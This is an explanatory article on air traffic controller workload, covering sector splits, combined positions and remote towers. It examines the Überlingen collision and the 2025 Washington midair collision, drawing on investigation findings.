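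Raising a sector's declared capacity would help a provider meet both kinds of target, since it reduces recorded delay at once and requires no new controllers. The increase may be justified if the sector has better equipment or simpler traffic than when its managers last set the figure. But recorded delay falls whether the controllers can really handle more traffic or the increase has used up their safety margin, so a provider also needs evidence from the sector itself, such as workload ratings, losses of separation and reports from the controllers who work there.

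## When are sectors split, combined or given a second controller?

Flow management fits the traffic to the controllers on duty. A supervisor can also change how many controllers share the traffic by splitting a sector, combining quiet sectors, or giving one sector a second controller.

Splitting sectors, combining them or adding a second controller depends on having qualified people nearby. According to the National Academies, an American en route controller qualifies for one area, typically five to nine sectors, and can work any sector in it. On a quiet night, one controller may handle the whole area as a single sector. As traffic picks up, the supervisor separates the sectors again and may add a second controller to each. Towers also combine positions, as the Washington tower had done before the 2025 collision.

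### Two controllers in one sector

When two people work an American en route sector, the lead is the radar controller, who talks to the pilots. The other is the radar associate, also called the data or D-side controller. The FAA's *Team Position Responsibilities* gives them these main duties:

| Work | Radar controller | Radar associate |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots | Operates the radio | Listens to the radio when nothing more urgent needs doing |
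| Other controllers | Makes and accepts handoffs by computer | Makes phone calls, including handoffs by voice |
| Planning | Scans the radar and compares it with the flight data | Manages the flight data and uses planning software to organise the traffic |
| Records | Enters the clearances they issue | Enters agreements made by phone, and clearances they hear the radar controller issue |
| Separation | Responsible | Responsible |

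A controller working alone does everything in both columns. Two controllers can divide the work flexibly because the FAA holds the whole team responsible for the sector. For example, the associate may accept a computer handoff for a busy radar controller but must tell that controller immediately. Keeping each other informed takes up some of the time they save by sharing the work.

The associate can catch mistakes because they follow the same traffic while doing different work. A clearance to the wrong altitude may stand out when the associate enters it in the computer or compares it with the flight plan. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, describes a more specific check at the Zurich centre in Switzerland. The second controller there, called the planning controller, received a paper strip for each flight about 20 minutes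 before it arrived and had to warn the radar controller if two flights would be too close where their routes crossed. These checks probably weaken when the sector is busiest, because the second controller then has the most phone calls to make and the least time to listen.

Adding a second controller also doesn't add a radio frequency. The second controller can take over phone calls and planning, but if pilots are already waiting to speak, the frequency stays just as crowded. Splitting the sector would give half the pilots their own frequency, but it would also require aircraft to change frequency and create new handoffs, which adding a controller does not. In exceptionally busy periods a third controller may join, though the National Academies note that centres don't usually plan for teams of three.

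### The Jacksonville split

In January 2025, the FAA split two busy sectors at its Jacksonville centre, which handles traffic over part of the Gulf coast. One of them, Sector 30, had covered everything from the surface up, and its traffic routinely exceeded its capacity. The FAA moved the airspace at and above 37,000 feet into a new Sector 31. ICAO's slides on airspace capacity list a 15-minute peak of 21 aircraft for the old sector, and peaks of 20 and 21 for the two that replaced it.

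The split nearly doubled capacity on paper, from 21 aircraft to 41. Dividing the airspace by altitude helped, because an aircraft cruising in the upper sector never has to pass through the lower one. But an aircraft that climbs through 37,000 feet takes a place in each sector in turn, so the pair can't necessarily handle twice as many flights. The 20 and 21 are also limits that the FAA set, not numbers of aircraft that controllers had been seen to handle. After about a month, the FAA reported that Sector 31 was opening regularly and traffic was spread more evenly.

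The second split had the same figures, 21 becoming 20 and 21, but worked less well at first. Staff opened the new Sector 21 less often because the extra traffic overwhelmed two neighbouring sectors. The FAA planned to add another high sector above those two in August or September 2025. Welch and colleagues point out in their 2013 paper that traffic along a route can't exceed the capacity of its most constrained sector. SKYbrary's *Sectorisation* warns that opening a sector doesn't guarantee a total capacity equal to the sum of the separate sectors' capacities, and that planners have to calculate the capacity of each arrangement.

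### Why do smaller sectors bring smaller gains?

The 2007 workload equation can estimate how much work a split adds. In the earlier example, a sector of 10,000 cubic nautical miles has 16 aircraft that each stay for 20 minutes. Suppose a supervisor gives half the aircraft to a second controller. If the split is by altitude and all the aircraft fly level, each one still spends 20 minutes in a single sector. If the new sectors are side by side, an aircraft spends 10 minutes in each, with an extra handoff between them.

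| Share of one controller's time | Before the split, 16 aircraft | One of two layers, 8 aircraft | One of two side-by-side halves, 8 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Transit | 20.0% | 10.0% | 20.0% |
| Recurring | 10.7% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| Conflict | 38.3% | 20.3% | 20.3% |
| Total (before rounding) | 79.0% | 45.6% | 55.6% |

Neither split brings the figure down to 39.5 per cent, half of the original 79 per cent, because each controller has their own background work. In the side-by-side split, transit work per controller doesn't fall either, because each has half as many aircraft at a time but the aircraft pass through in half the time.

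With the same limit of 80 per cent, the undivided sector can hold about 16 aircraft. Two side-by-side halves can hold about 22 together, and four quarters about 28, so the number of aircraft per controller falls from 16 to 11 to 7. Each aircraft stays in a quarter for only five minutes, which is SKYbrary's rough lower limit for an efficient sector.

Welch and colleagues' 2013 model gives how many aircraft can pass through sectors of different sizes in an hour. Its figures differ from those in the example above because it uses different task times and the crossing times of actual American sectors.

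| Sector volume (cubic nautical miles) | Aircraft per hour |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | About 50 |
| 5,000 | About 120 |
| 80,000 | About 70 |

A very large sector can hold more aircraft at once than a medium one, but each aircraft stays longer and needs more monitoring, so fewer pass through in an hour. In sectors smaller than 5,000 cubic miles, hourly flow drops mainly because of conflicts. Two sectors of 5,000 cubic miles could together handle about 240 aircraft an hour. Dividing the same airspace into five sectors of 2,000 cubic miles would raise that only to about 250, even if no flight crossed more than one sector.

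Small sectors can still be worthwhile where many routes run close together, because each controller has fewer routes to watch. Welch and colleagues think this makes up for the lower flow through each sector. Software for drawing sectors usually includes some protection against making them too small. Flener and Pearson (2012) reviewed such programs in *Automatic Airspace Sectorisation*. They found that some require every flight to stay in a sector for a minimum time, such as two minutes, so that the coordination is worth the effort. Some also keep routes a minimum distance inside the boundary, such as 10 nautical miles, so that a controller can resolve a conflict without involving the neighbouring sector.

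### Splitting takes work too

A supervisor might open another sector when the forecast exceeds 90 per cent of the present sector's capacity, or when more than 20 aircraft would be on its frequency at once. These are examples from *ATM Sector Management*, and each centre sets its own. Thunderstorms, complicated traffic or tests of new equipment can also be reasons. The change then goes roughly as follows:

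1. The new sector's controllers check their equipment and tell the neighbouring sectors that they are opening.
2. The controller who has the traffic briefs them on conflicts, agreements with other sectors, pilots' requests and the weather.
3. The aircraft in the new sector's airspace change to its frequency, and its controllers take responsibility for them.

Splitting a sector gives the original controller more work until the last aircraft has moved. Suppose they have 16 aircraft, which take up 79 per cent of their time, as in the example. Eight aircraft must change frequency, at 9 seconds of radio time each (from Brazil's capacity example), and the briefing takes two minutes (an invented figure). That adds 192 seconds of work, which would take about 15 minutes to fit into the 21 per cent of their time that is free. With 12 aircraft, six of which have to move, it would take between six and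 seven minutes.

A controller who is already overloaded when a sector is split has to rush the briefing or neglect the traffic, and either could leave a conflict unnoticed. A late split also puts the incoming controllers at risk, because they start with a heavy workload and an incomplete picture of the traffic. *ATM Sector Management* therefore recommends opening a sector 10 to 20 minutes before the traffic arrives. It also advises spacing out frequency changes, because too many at once can block the frequency or send an aircraft to the wrong one.

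Sectors can also open too early. If the expected traffic doesn't come, controllers who could have been resting may work for three or four hours without a break.

The best time to merge sectors is when traffic is light and controllers have resolved most conflicts. Someone usually keeps listening to the closed sector's frequency for at least 30 more minutes, presumably in case a pilot calls on it. Supervisors should merge sectors only if they expect them to stay merged for at least 30 to 40 minutes, because every change requires new briefings and frequency changes.

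*ATM Sector Management* describes these risks without giving error rates, so it doesn't show how much more dangerous the minutes around a change are than the rest of a shift. Better forecasts should at least reduce late or unnecessary changes. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *More efficient airspace management* describes software that helps supervisors choose an arrangement of sectors from flight data, staffing and the weather. In trials, capacity at peak times rose by 10 per cent and the number of delayed flights fell by 5 per cent. These figures come from the European programme that develops such tools and has an interest in their success.

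### Überlingen: one controller, two workstations

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, in airspace that the Zurich centre controlled. All 71 people on board both aircraft died.

Zurich had two controllers on duty that night. About 20 minutes before the collision, one of them went to rest in a lounge, as was usual when traffic was light. The other took charge of the centre's entire airspace and did the work of radar controller, planner and supervisor. Technicians were changing the computer system, so the radar was running in a reduced mode without its visual conflict alert, and the direct phone lines to other centres were soon off as well. The remaining controller didn't know the alert was missing. The outgoing supervisor had mentioned the technical work only in general terms, and neither controller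 had read the written instructions.

Then a delayed Airbus arrived for Friedrichshafen, an airport whose approaches Zurich also handled. Neither controller had known it was coming when the second one left. To guide it in, the remaining controller had to move back and forth between his workstation and the next one, which used a different frequency and a radar display set to a different scale. Pilots on one frequency couldn't hear those on the other, so they sometimes called at the same time. The backup phone also failed, and he spent longer than he intended trying to reach Friedrichshafen's tower.

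Meanwhile, the Boeing and the Tupolev were converging at right angles, both at 36,000 feet. An alert warned a controller at the Karlsruhe centre about two minutes before the collision, but eleven attempts to phone Zurich failed. Zurich's controller noticed the conflict with less than a minute left and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, onboard collision-avoidance equipment instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew kept descending, as the controller had told them to. When the Boeing's crew reported that they were descending too, the Airbus was calling on the other frequency, and the controller didn't hear them.

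The Zurich controller was responsible for three aircraft, far below any limit based on aircraft count. But he also had a second frequency and a second display to work with, and had to walk between two workstations, none of which an aircraft count measures. Modern equipment can let one controller use all the frequencies of a merged sector from one position. Zurich had merged the rest of its airspace onto one workstation, but the Friedrichshafen approach was handled from another. The centre's manual required a controller guiding an approach by radar to give it their full attention, so BFU concluded that the situation called for at least two controllers.

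Zurich had once scheduled three controllers at night, so that two could work while the third rested. A staff shortage reduced this to two, but the long rest breaks continued, leaving one controller to work alone. Management had known about the practice for years and tolerated it, and BFU listed this tolerance among the causes of the accident.

The centre's written rules for working a sector alone by day required the supervisor to check the traffic frequently, and the controller had to be able to get help in time from the supervisor or a neighbouring sector. At night there was no supervisor and no other open sector, and the resting colleague was out of earshot. The controller believed he could manage, and BFU thought he would probably have hesitated to interrupt his colleague's break.

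Several other people were in the control room, but none was working as a second controller. The assistant had no training in monitoring traffic. A member of staff was there to support the controller during the technical work, but nobody had told the controller. He had also been working alone during a loss of separation in May 2001. BFU didn't see the earlier incident as a reason to doubt his competence, but noted that on both occasions nobody else was in a position to catch a mistake.

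A second controller would have had a good chance of noticing the conflict earlier, though other protections failed too. BFU estimated that the visual alert would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision. Eurocontrol's simulations showed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed the first instructions from their collision-avoidance equipment. BFU also blamed unclear and contradictory international rules on what pilots should do when that equipment's instructions conflict with a controller's.

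According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, the Swiss provider Skyguide accepted the criticism of its training and safety management. The BFU had already recommended in July 2003 that Zurich keep at least two controllers actively working at all times, one as radar controller and one as planner. It also recommended additional controllers to cover breaks, and a third working controller whenever the centre handled approaches to Friedrichshafen, unless Zurich's approach unit took them over.

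## What part did combined positions play in the 2025 Washington collision?

At 8:48 pm on 29 January 2025, a regional jet arriving from Wichita and an army Black Hawk helicopter collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. One controller in the airport's tower was covering both the local control position, which handles the runways and the airliners using them, and the helicopter control position, which handles helicopters crossing the tower's airspace. The tower had enough controllers on duty, whereas at Zurich on the night of the Überlingen collision, one controller was working alone because the only other one on duty had gone to rest.

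The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates air accidents, investigated the collision for a year. It concluded that the two positions should have been separate at the time, and that the workload from combining them was one of several causes.

### The controller's last 20 minutes

The controller took over the combined positions at 7:28 pm. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) uses radar and radio recordings to show how many aircraft he was handling.

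| Time before the collision | Airplanes | Helicopters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 20 minutes | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| About 13 minutes | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 7 minutes | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| About 3½ minutes | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| About 90 seconds | 7 | 5 | 12 |

In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, the board's chairwoman, Homendy, gave Congress the full analysis, which puts the range over those 20 minutes at 7 to 12 aircraft. The controller told investigators that he had felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the collision, around the time of the first peak of 10. He thought about asking for someone to take over the helicopters, but then one left and the traffic seemed manageable again. He said he would have asked if he had received two more helicopters.

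Between 7 minutes and 90 seconds before the collision, the controller's total rose from 8 aircraft to 12, but only one of the additional four was a helicopter. Traffic passed the level that had troubled him earlier without the signal he was waiting for. He remembered his workload as decreasing at that point, but the NTSB thought it more likely that he had begun to feel overwhelmed again.

The radio recordings support the NTSB's view. The controller had been making about 4.5 transmissions a minute, but this rose to 7.7 in the last three minutes before the collision. He spent 49 per cent of the last 18 minutes talking or listening to pilots, and 60 per cent of the last two. Brazil's capacity formula allows the same 60 per cent for radio calls where controllers have radar. The comparison is rough, because the formula is meant for sectors and for much longer periods, but it suggests that the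 radio alone was taking about as much of his time as a planner would allow. He also had to watch the runways. In the last two minutes, he exchanged 29 transmissions with the pilots of six aircraft and was responsible for six others that he didn't speak to.

About five minutes before the collision, he had asked the jet's crew to land on runway 33 instead of the main runway, runway 1. Airliners were waiting to take off from runway 1, and arrivals were too close together to let them out. Sending an arrival to runway 33 made a gap, but it also took the jet across the route that helicopters followed along the river. The last two minutes then went as follows:

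1. The controller told the helicopter's crew about a jet "circling" to runway 33. Because of poor reception, they didn't hear the word "circling". The instructor pilot replied that he had the jet in sight and asked to keep clear of it by eye, which is called visual separation. The controller approved.
2. The controller turned to other traffic. He put an airliner on runway 1 and cleared it for an immediate takeoff, told another that had just landed where to leave the runway, and dealt with an Air Force helicopter and a medical helicopter. Some pilots called at the same time and blocked each other.
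3. Twenty-six seconds before the collision, the tower's software raised a conflict alert, according to Soper (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*. The aircraft were 1.6 miles apart.
4. About six seconds later, the controller asked the helicopter's crew whether they had the jet in sight, and then told them to pass behind it. Someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds at that moment, so the crew never heard the words "pass behind that".
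5. The instructor pilot again said he had the traffic in sight and asked for visual separation, and the controller approved. When the aircraft collided, the controller was talking to an airliner that had been trying to reach him for more than a minute.

The controller had also intended to tell the jet's crew about the helicopter, but he never did. The NTSB concluded that he should have given both crews a safety alert with the other aircraft's position and an instruction such as a turn or a climb. Either crew could then have acted in time.

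Asking whether the helicopter's crew could see the jet took less thought than working out a direction, a distance and a manoeuvre. Sperandio found that controllers simplify their messages as traffic increases, and the NTSB similarly explained that high workload left the controller little capacity for anything more demanding. But this shortcut worked only if the crew were looking at the right airplane, and they probably weren't.

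### Would a separate helicopter controller have helped?

The tower had fewer staff than its target, but the NTSB found that enough were present. The decision to combine the positions "was not the result of insufficient staffing", and the supervisor could have separated them with the people available. Three fully certified controllers were on a break outside the control room.

Homendy also reports the finding that keeping the positions continuously combined increased the controller's workload and harmed his performance and situation awareness. Another is that they should have been separated at the time of the accident because of the volume and complexity of the traffic. A third is that if they had been separated, the helicopter's crew "might have received a more timely and effective traffic advisory". This is weaker than a finding that a second controller would have prevented the collision.

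The NTSB worked out how separate helicopter and local control positions would have split the traffic 90 seconds before the collision. The local controller and his assistant would have had 7 airplanes, and a helicopter controller would have had 5 helicopters. Seven is well below the 10 at which the local controller had felt overwhelmed.

However, dividing traffic by aircraft type leaves many possible conflicts between one controller's aircraft and the other's. Twelve aircraft make 66 pairs, 35 of which include an airplane and a helicopter. Many of those 35 pairs could never have collided, because some airplanes were on the ground and some helicopters were miles away. But the jet and the Black Hawk were one of the 35, so the two controllers would still have needed to coordinate.

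The tower's procedures dealt with this by making the helicopter controller responsible for keeping helicopters away from arrivals and departures. A controller with only five aircraft to talk to would have had more time to notice that the Black Hawk was approaching the jet's path. They could have told the helicopter to wait until the jet had landed, or described its position in more detail. Army pilots told investigators that the tower quite often held helicopters when an airplane was landing on runway 33. This makes the NTSB's "might" plausible, though nobody can know what another controller would have done.

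Helicopters and airplanes also used different radio frequencies, a problem that separate controllers would not have solved. The tower kept both frequencies in use even when one person covered the two positions, partly because this made it easier to split the positions again. Pilots on either frequency could hear the controller but not the pilots on the other. If they had shared a frequency, the helicopter's crew could have heard the jet's crew accept the change to runway 33. But a shared frequency would have been more crowded, and more calls might have blocked each other.

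### Why did the positions stay combined?

Soper shows that the tower's rule weakened between 2016 and 2024. Under the 2016 version, helicopter control "must be open". In the 2023 version it "must normally be decombined", and in the 2024 version it "should normally be decombined". The 2024 version applied from 10 am to 9:30 pm on weekdays, so it covered the Wednesday evening of the collision. But the two positions had been combined since 3:40 pm, and separate controllers had staffed them for only about an hour and 20 minutes that day. The supervisor called combining them "standard".

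He was allowed to combine the positions after considering seven factors, including the weather, staffing and the number of helicopters. The rules didn't explain how to weigh these factors or give a number of aircraft at which to separate the positions. The airport did have traffic limits, such as 36 arrivals an hour in good weather, but these excluded helicopters only passing through.

In June 2023, the tower also stopped requiring supervisors to log when they combined the positions, and in June 2024 it stopped requiring them to log why. As a result, investigators couldn't establish why the positions were combined that afternoon. The NTSB thought having to write down a reason would have made supervisors more likely to consider the risks. Traffic managers at en route centres, by contrast, must log each red alert and how the sector was staffed.

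Some of the tower's controllers had good reasons to prefer combined positions. One said that when there were few helicopters, combining the positions avoided a lot of back-and-forth with a colleague and helped him "build a bigger picture" of the traffic. A second agreed that it reduced coordination, but said that separate positions put another person on watch, made the frequencies less crowded and made a sudden influx of helicopters easier to handle. A third thought that combining the positions could reduce situation awareness, because the controller's attention was continuously divided.

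These opinions are compatible if the better arrangement depends on traffic. Telling a colleague about one helicopter may take more work than handling it, but handling five probably takes more work than coordinating with a colleague about them. The NTSB criticized this tower for keeping the positions combined after traffic had become too heavy for that arrangement, but it didn't recommend that towers stop combining positions.

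Closely spaced arrivals added to the controllers' work. The tower had asked the approach facility to keep arrivals at least 4 miles apart so that airliners could take off between them, but 9 of the 16 gaps the NTSB examined were shorter. In 2023 the approach facility asked to cut the limit on arrivals from 36 an hour to 32. According to the tower's operations manager, district managers called the request "too political". The controllers got used to making up for the lack of space, and the manager described their attitude as "just make it work".

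At about 8:38 pm, close to the time when the local controller felt overwhelmed, the approach facility phoned the supervisor and asked to drop the 4-mile requirement. He agreed, which suggests that he didn't know how hard the controller was working. His decision didn't cause the short gap in front of the jet, because the jet was already in sequence.

### The people and the alerts around him

Two people in the control room could have noticed what the local controller missed. One was his assistant, whose main duties were to watch the traffic and warn him of conflicts. She normally managed traffic flow and was working as assistant to keep her qualification current. Because the positions were combined, she also had to monitor the helicopter and airplane frequencies. As the two aircraft converged, she was writing down what the helicopters were doing.

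Taking notes is a routine part of the job, and the NTSB accepted that she was busy too. But it concluded that she should have watched the aircraft and left the notes until traffic eased. Combining the positions had therefore added to the work of both the controller and the person who was supposed to catch his mistakes.

The other person was the supervisor, who had been on the supervisor's position since 6:23 pm, almost two and a half hours, and had worked various positions for more than four hours. Under an agreement with their union, American controllers should not have to work more than two hours without a break, but the agreement doesn't cover supervisors. The NTSB cited a 1989 simulator study in which people who had been on a task for more than 90 minutes took longer to notice complex problems, such as two aircraft at the same altitude on the same path.

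The NTSB concluded that the supervisor was probably less alert than he should have been, because of his time on the position and his complacency. It had no direct measurement of his alertness, and he said he had felt good that day. His memory of the traffic is stronger evidence. He said that in the hour before the collision the tower was working "one helicopter at a time", but the recordings show three to five at the times in the table. Asked to rate the complexity of the traffic from 1 to 5, the local controller said 3 or 4, the assistant said 4, and the supervisor, who had to decide whether to separate the positions, said 2.

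The controller may also have been used to traffic this busy. He and the assistant controller both described it as normal for the time of day, and long experience of busy traffic without an accident can make it seem safe.

The tower's procedures and training documents gave controllers no guidance on how to judge their own workload or when to ask for relief. The local controller had to come up with a threshold while he was busy, and he based it on helicopters. A supervisor who hears no request may reasonably assume the controller is coping, while the controller may assume the supervisor would step in if the traffic looked too heavy. Wilson (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, notes that supervisors also had no tool for assessing such risks as they arose.

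The conflict alert was the last safeguard in the tower. Controllers said they heard it often, including for aircraft that were already moving away from each other. In the half hour before the collision, it was audible in the background of 18 of the controller's transmissions. Some of these transmissions picked up the same continuing alert, and the available radar replay shows five separate alerts in the last 18 minutes. The alert sounded and looked the same whether a conflict was trivial or urgent.

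The NTSB cited a 2007 study which estimated that 81 to 87 per cent of 607 conflict alerts at American facilities were nuisance alerts. People can learn to ignore a warning that is often false, and Wilson lists this desensitisation as a concern at Washington. The evidence that it affected the local controller is weak, though. He took about six seconds to respond to the alert, partly because he was finishing an exchange with another helicopter. A more distinctive alert might have saved a few seconds or prompted a firmer instruction. It may have mattered more for the supervisor, who didn't remember hearing the alert.

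### Workload beside the other causes

The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* includes the combined positions in the official probable cause as one of the "additional causal factors", along with the lack of a process for assessing risks as they arose. It first lists the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path, the FAA's failure to review the route and act on warnings, and the air traffic system's overreliance on visual separation.

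A helicopter flying at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet over the river's eastern shore would pass only about 75 feet below an airplane descending normally to runway 33, and the gap was even smaller further west. After a near miss in the same area in 2013, a group of the tower's controllers proposed moving the route, but the FAA didn't act on the proposal. Between January 2018 and February 2025, helicopters on this route or the one joining it came within 500 feet of an airplane 348 times, according to FAA data.

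The helicopter was also higher than its crew thought. The collision happened at about 278 feet, but the NTSB estimated that the crew's altimeter was reading about 100 feet too low, so they would have seen roughly 178 feet and believed they were within the limit. Each source of error in the altimeter system was within its permitted tolerance, but the errors could add up to more than 100 feet. About half of 523 helicopter flights along this part of the route exceeded the maximum altitude at some point.

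Visual separation was supposed to keep the helicopter and the jet apart. Without it, the rules required 1.5 miles horizontally or 500 feet vertically between them, which would often have meant holding helicopters or sending airliners around for another approach. A former operations manager said the tower relied on pilots to keep themselves apart "99% of the time". When the controller first mentioned the jet that night, it was one of five airplanes approaching from the south, which would have looked like a cluster of lights from the helicopter. The instructor pilot replied almost at once that he had the jet in sight. The NTSB concluded that he had not positively identified it and was probably looking at a different airplane.

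These causes are connected to the controller's workload. Visual separation was attractive because it reduced his work, and he sent the jet to runway 33 to make room for departures. Both helped him handle more traffic, but together they put the jet above a helicopter whose crew were looking elsewhere. A separate helicopter controller might have noticed in time. Moving the helicopter route would have removed this conflict however many aircraft the controller was handling, which is a good reason for the NTSB to put the route first.

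### What has the FAA done since?

The NTSB can only recommend changes, as Axios' *D.C. helicopter, jet collision fueled by array of failures, NTSB say* (2026) points out, and the FAA decides whether to make them. Of the 33 recommendations that the NTSB made to the FAA in January 2026, several concern combined positions and the people who decide on them:

- limit how long supervisors may work without relief;
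- give supervisors a tool for assessing risks during a shift;
- require every tower to log when it combines another position with local control, and why;
- study whether all aircraft at Washington should share a frequency when the positions are combined;
- make conflict alerts show how serious a conflict is.

The FAA had already dealt with the most immediate dangers. In March 2025 it removed the part of the helicopter route that passed the airport. The FAA's *Timeline of Actions Since DCA Midair* also says that the agency temporarily ended visual separation between helicopters and airplanes there in February 2025 and increased the tower's staffing and support in April. The FAA reduced the limit on arrivals from 36 an hour to 30, below the rate the approach facility had requested in 2023.

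According to the NTSB's report, the tower had 25 certified controllers available to work shifts at the time of the collision and 20 in January 2026. The number of available supervisors fell from four to three, although more people were in training. With fewer controllers, supervisors will find it harder to keep the helicopter position separate, even if they want to.

On 19 May 2026, the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, told a Senate hearing that the agency was making progress on 19 of 35 recommendations, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Administrator Bedford Updates Senate Commerce on Post DCA-Crash Safety Improvements* (2026). The 35 presumably include two urgent ones from March 2025. The count doesn't show whether the limits for supervisors or the logging requirement are among the 19, or whether work on any of the 19 is complete. The aviation outlet AIN (2026) reported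 that it was still unclear whether the NTSB would accept the FAA's approach to many of the recommendations.

The Department of Transportation's inspector general planned to start an audit of the FAA by September 2026, according to The Air Current. The NTSB had asked for an audit of how air traffic facilities manage safety and share data, a broader subject than combined positions. To learn how often and why towers combine positions, auditors would need the kind of log that Washington's tower had stopped keeping.

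## Can one controller run several airports from a remote tower?

The Washington controller covered two positions at one airport, but a controller in a remote tower can cover two airports and may be hundreds of miles from both. Trials in Norway, Ireland and Germany suggest that this can work where traffic is light, but there is no confirmed case of it as a permanent everyday service.

### A tower without windows

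In a remote tower, the controller watches the airport on video instead of through a window. Cameras at the airport send pictures over data links to a distant room, where screens show the runway and its surroundings. A camera that turns and zooms replaces binoculars. The controller talks to pilots through radio equipment at the airport, switches the runway lights from the workstation and reads the local weather from sensors. Some systems also play sound from the airfield.

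Software can label each aircraft on the screen, draw a frame around anything that moves or add an infrared picture. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) warns that controllers may come to depend on these features, so its *Guidance Material on remote aerodrome air traffic services* (2023) advises providers to have procedures for when the features fail. A broken data link would be worse, because the pictures, the radio and the lights all rely on it. EASA recommends two physically separate connections to each airport, plus a third for emergency radio unless the centre is close enough to use ordinary backup radios.

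A remote tower centre may contain several workstations, each with its own screens. It can share out the airports in different ways:

- **Single operation:** one workstation serves one airport at a time. The SESAR Joint Undertaking gives the example of a centre at Arlanda in Sweden, planned with one controller for each of four airports.
- **Switching:** a controller closes the service at one airport and opens it at another. EASA still counts this as single operation.
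- **Advanced sequential operation:** one person looks after two airports, but aircraft may move at only one of them at a time. Norway's aviation authority approved this in 2022, according to International Airport Review's *Avinor's digital Remote Tower Centre is one step closer to multiple towers* (2022).
- **Multiple operation:** one person serves two or more airports, and aircraft may move at all of them at once.

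The person at the workstation is sometimes a flight information officer rather than a controller, as at many small Norwegian airports. Information officers tell pilots about other traffic but don't issue clearances. When two airports get busy at the same time, a controller can tell one aircraft to wait, but an information officer can only warn the pilot of a delay, or ask another air traffic unit or the airport operator to arrange one.

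### What the trials found

In an early live trial, one person in Bodø provided flight information to both Røst airport and the heliport at Værøy, which are on islands off northern Norway. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Remote tower for two low-density airports* describes the traffic at both as very light, so the trial is weak evidence that one person could serve two busier airports.

Ireland tried it with larger airports. The Irish Aviation Authority (IAA) put cameras at Cork and Shannon and a control room in Dublin, and ran 50 trials in 2016. Some trials covered one airport, and others covered both, with aircraft moving at the two airports either in turn or at the same time. The safety assessment concluded that the service was at least as safe as the local towers'. The IAA (2017) drew a narrower conclusion, that one controller would "almost certainly" be able to serve more than one *low-volume*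 airport, subject to further safety assessments, approval and consultation.

The German research institute DLR and its partners tested having one controller handle up to three airports in four simulation experiments between November 2017 and December 2018. Air Traffic Management's *DLR tests new multiple remote tower concept* (2019) reports that controllers handled bad weather, changes of runway direction, runway inspections and emergencies, while coordinating with approach controllers, the weather service and airport operators. Afterwards, the controllers said that the method was easy to learn and that safety had not suffered in any run. The article gives no workload ratings or error counts. In the FAA and NASA simulation described earlier, most controllers kept accepting aircraft after losses of separation had begun, so the confidence of the controllers in the DLR experiments is limited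 evidence of safety.

Rare mistakes are also hard to find in trials of this size. Even if nobody had confused the two airports in 50 trials, the true rate could still be as high as 6 per cent per trial, because a rate that high would produce no cases in 50 trials about 1 time in 20. An airport that is open every day needs a far lower rate.

Later European work added four simulations and a shadow-mode trial, in which a new system runs on live traffic alongside the old one. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Small airports benefit from multiple remote tower services* says these covered two or three airports. The Spanish supplier Indra and the Norwegian provider Avinor also simulated Røst, Haugesund and Bodø. Corporate Travel Community's *Indra and Avinor jointly test remote ATC tower operations* reports their announcement that initial results "clearly indicate" that one controller can handle several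 airports. Both companies stood to gain from that result.

### When both airports need attention

According to EASA, the European trials showed that total traffic and its complexity generally affect workload more than the number of airports does. An invented example suggests why. Suppose each takeoff or landing takes five minutes of close attention, movements at the same airport never overlap, and the airports' schedules are unrelated. An airport with two movements an hour then needs attention a sixth of the time, and two such airports both need it at once 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36 of the time.

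| Airports | Movements per hour at each | Movements per hour in total | Minutes per hour when at least two airports need attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 6.7 |

Six movements an hour cause about the same overlap at two airports as at three. Doubling the traffic at two airports quadruples the overlap. The table leaves out the effort of remembering which airport is which, which probably does grow with the number of airports.

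Real schedules are related, which can make the controller's job easier or harder. If both airports have a flight to the same city at 7 am, they will be busy at the same time every morning. Planners can look for such clashes when they pair airports or draw up the roster. Once flight plans arrive, the controller can plan a single sequence for both airports and ask for a flight to wait at its origin. In the last few minutes, the controller can still delay an engine start at one airport or slow an arrival while an aircraft lands at the other.

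### Mixing up the airports

Runway numbers come from compass headings, so two airports can each have a runway 25. "Cleared to land runway 25" is then ambiguous to a pilot at one airport who hears it when it was meant for the other. Whether pilots hear the other airport's clearances depends on how the provider sets up the radio.

If each airport keeps a separate frequency, pilots at one can't hear the controller talking to someone at the other, so they may call during that conversation, as at Zurich and Washington. The controller may also transmit on the wrong frequency. Linking the frequencies lets everyone hear everything, which removes the risk of using the wrong frequency and makes interruptions less likely, but pilots then hear instructions meant for another airport. The European trials favoured linked frequencies for aircraft and separate ones for ground vehicles. EASA advises providers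 to consider including the airport's name in clearances where runway names are similar. It also suggests giving vehicles at each airport their own series of call signs, such as numbers beginning with 1 at one airport and 2 at the other.

Controllers can also confuse the pictures, because two small airfields may look much alike in the dark or under the same grey sky. In the trials, it helped to print each airport's name and compass directions over the video, and to play its sound from the direction of the matching screen. EASA suggests placing the cameras in a similar position relative to the runway at every airport, so that the controller doesn't have to reorient at each glance. But this makes the views more alike, so the printed names become more important.

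When the weather differs between two airports, the controller has to keep two sets of conditions in mind and apply the right one to each call. Fog at one airport may require low-visibility procedures while the other has a clear sky and visual flights. A wind shift may reverse the runway direction at one and not the other. The room lighting can also be wrong for one of the screens if it is dark at one airport and still light at the other.

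### What happens in an emergency?

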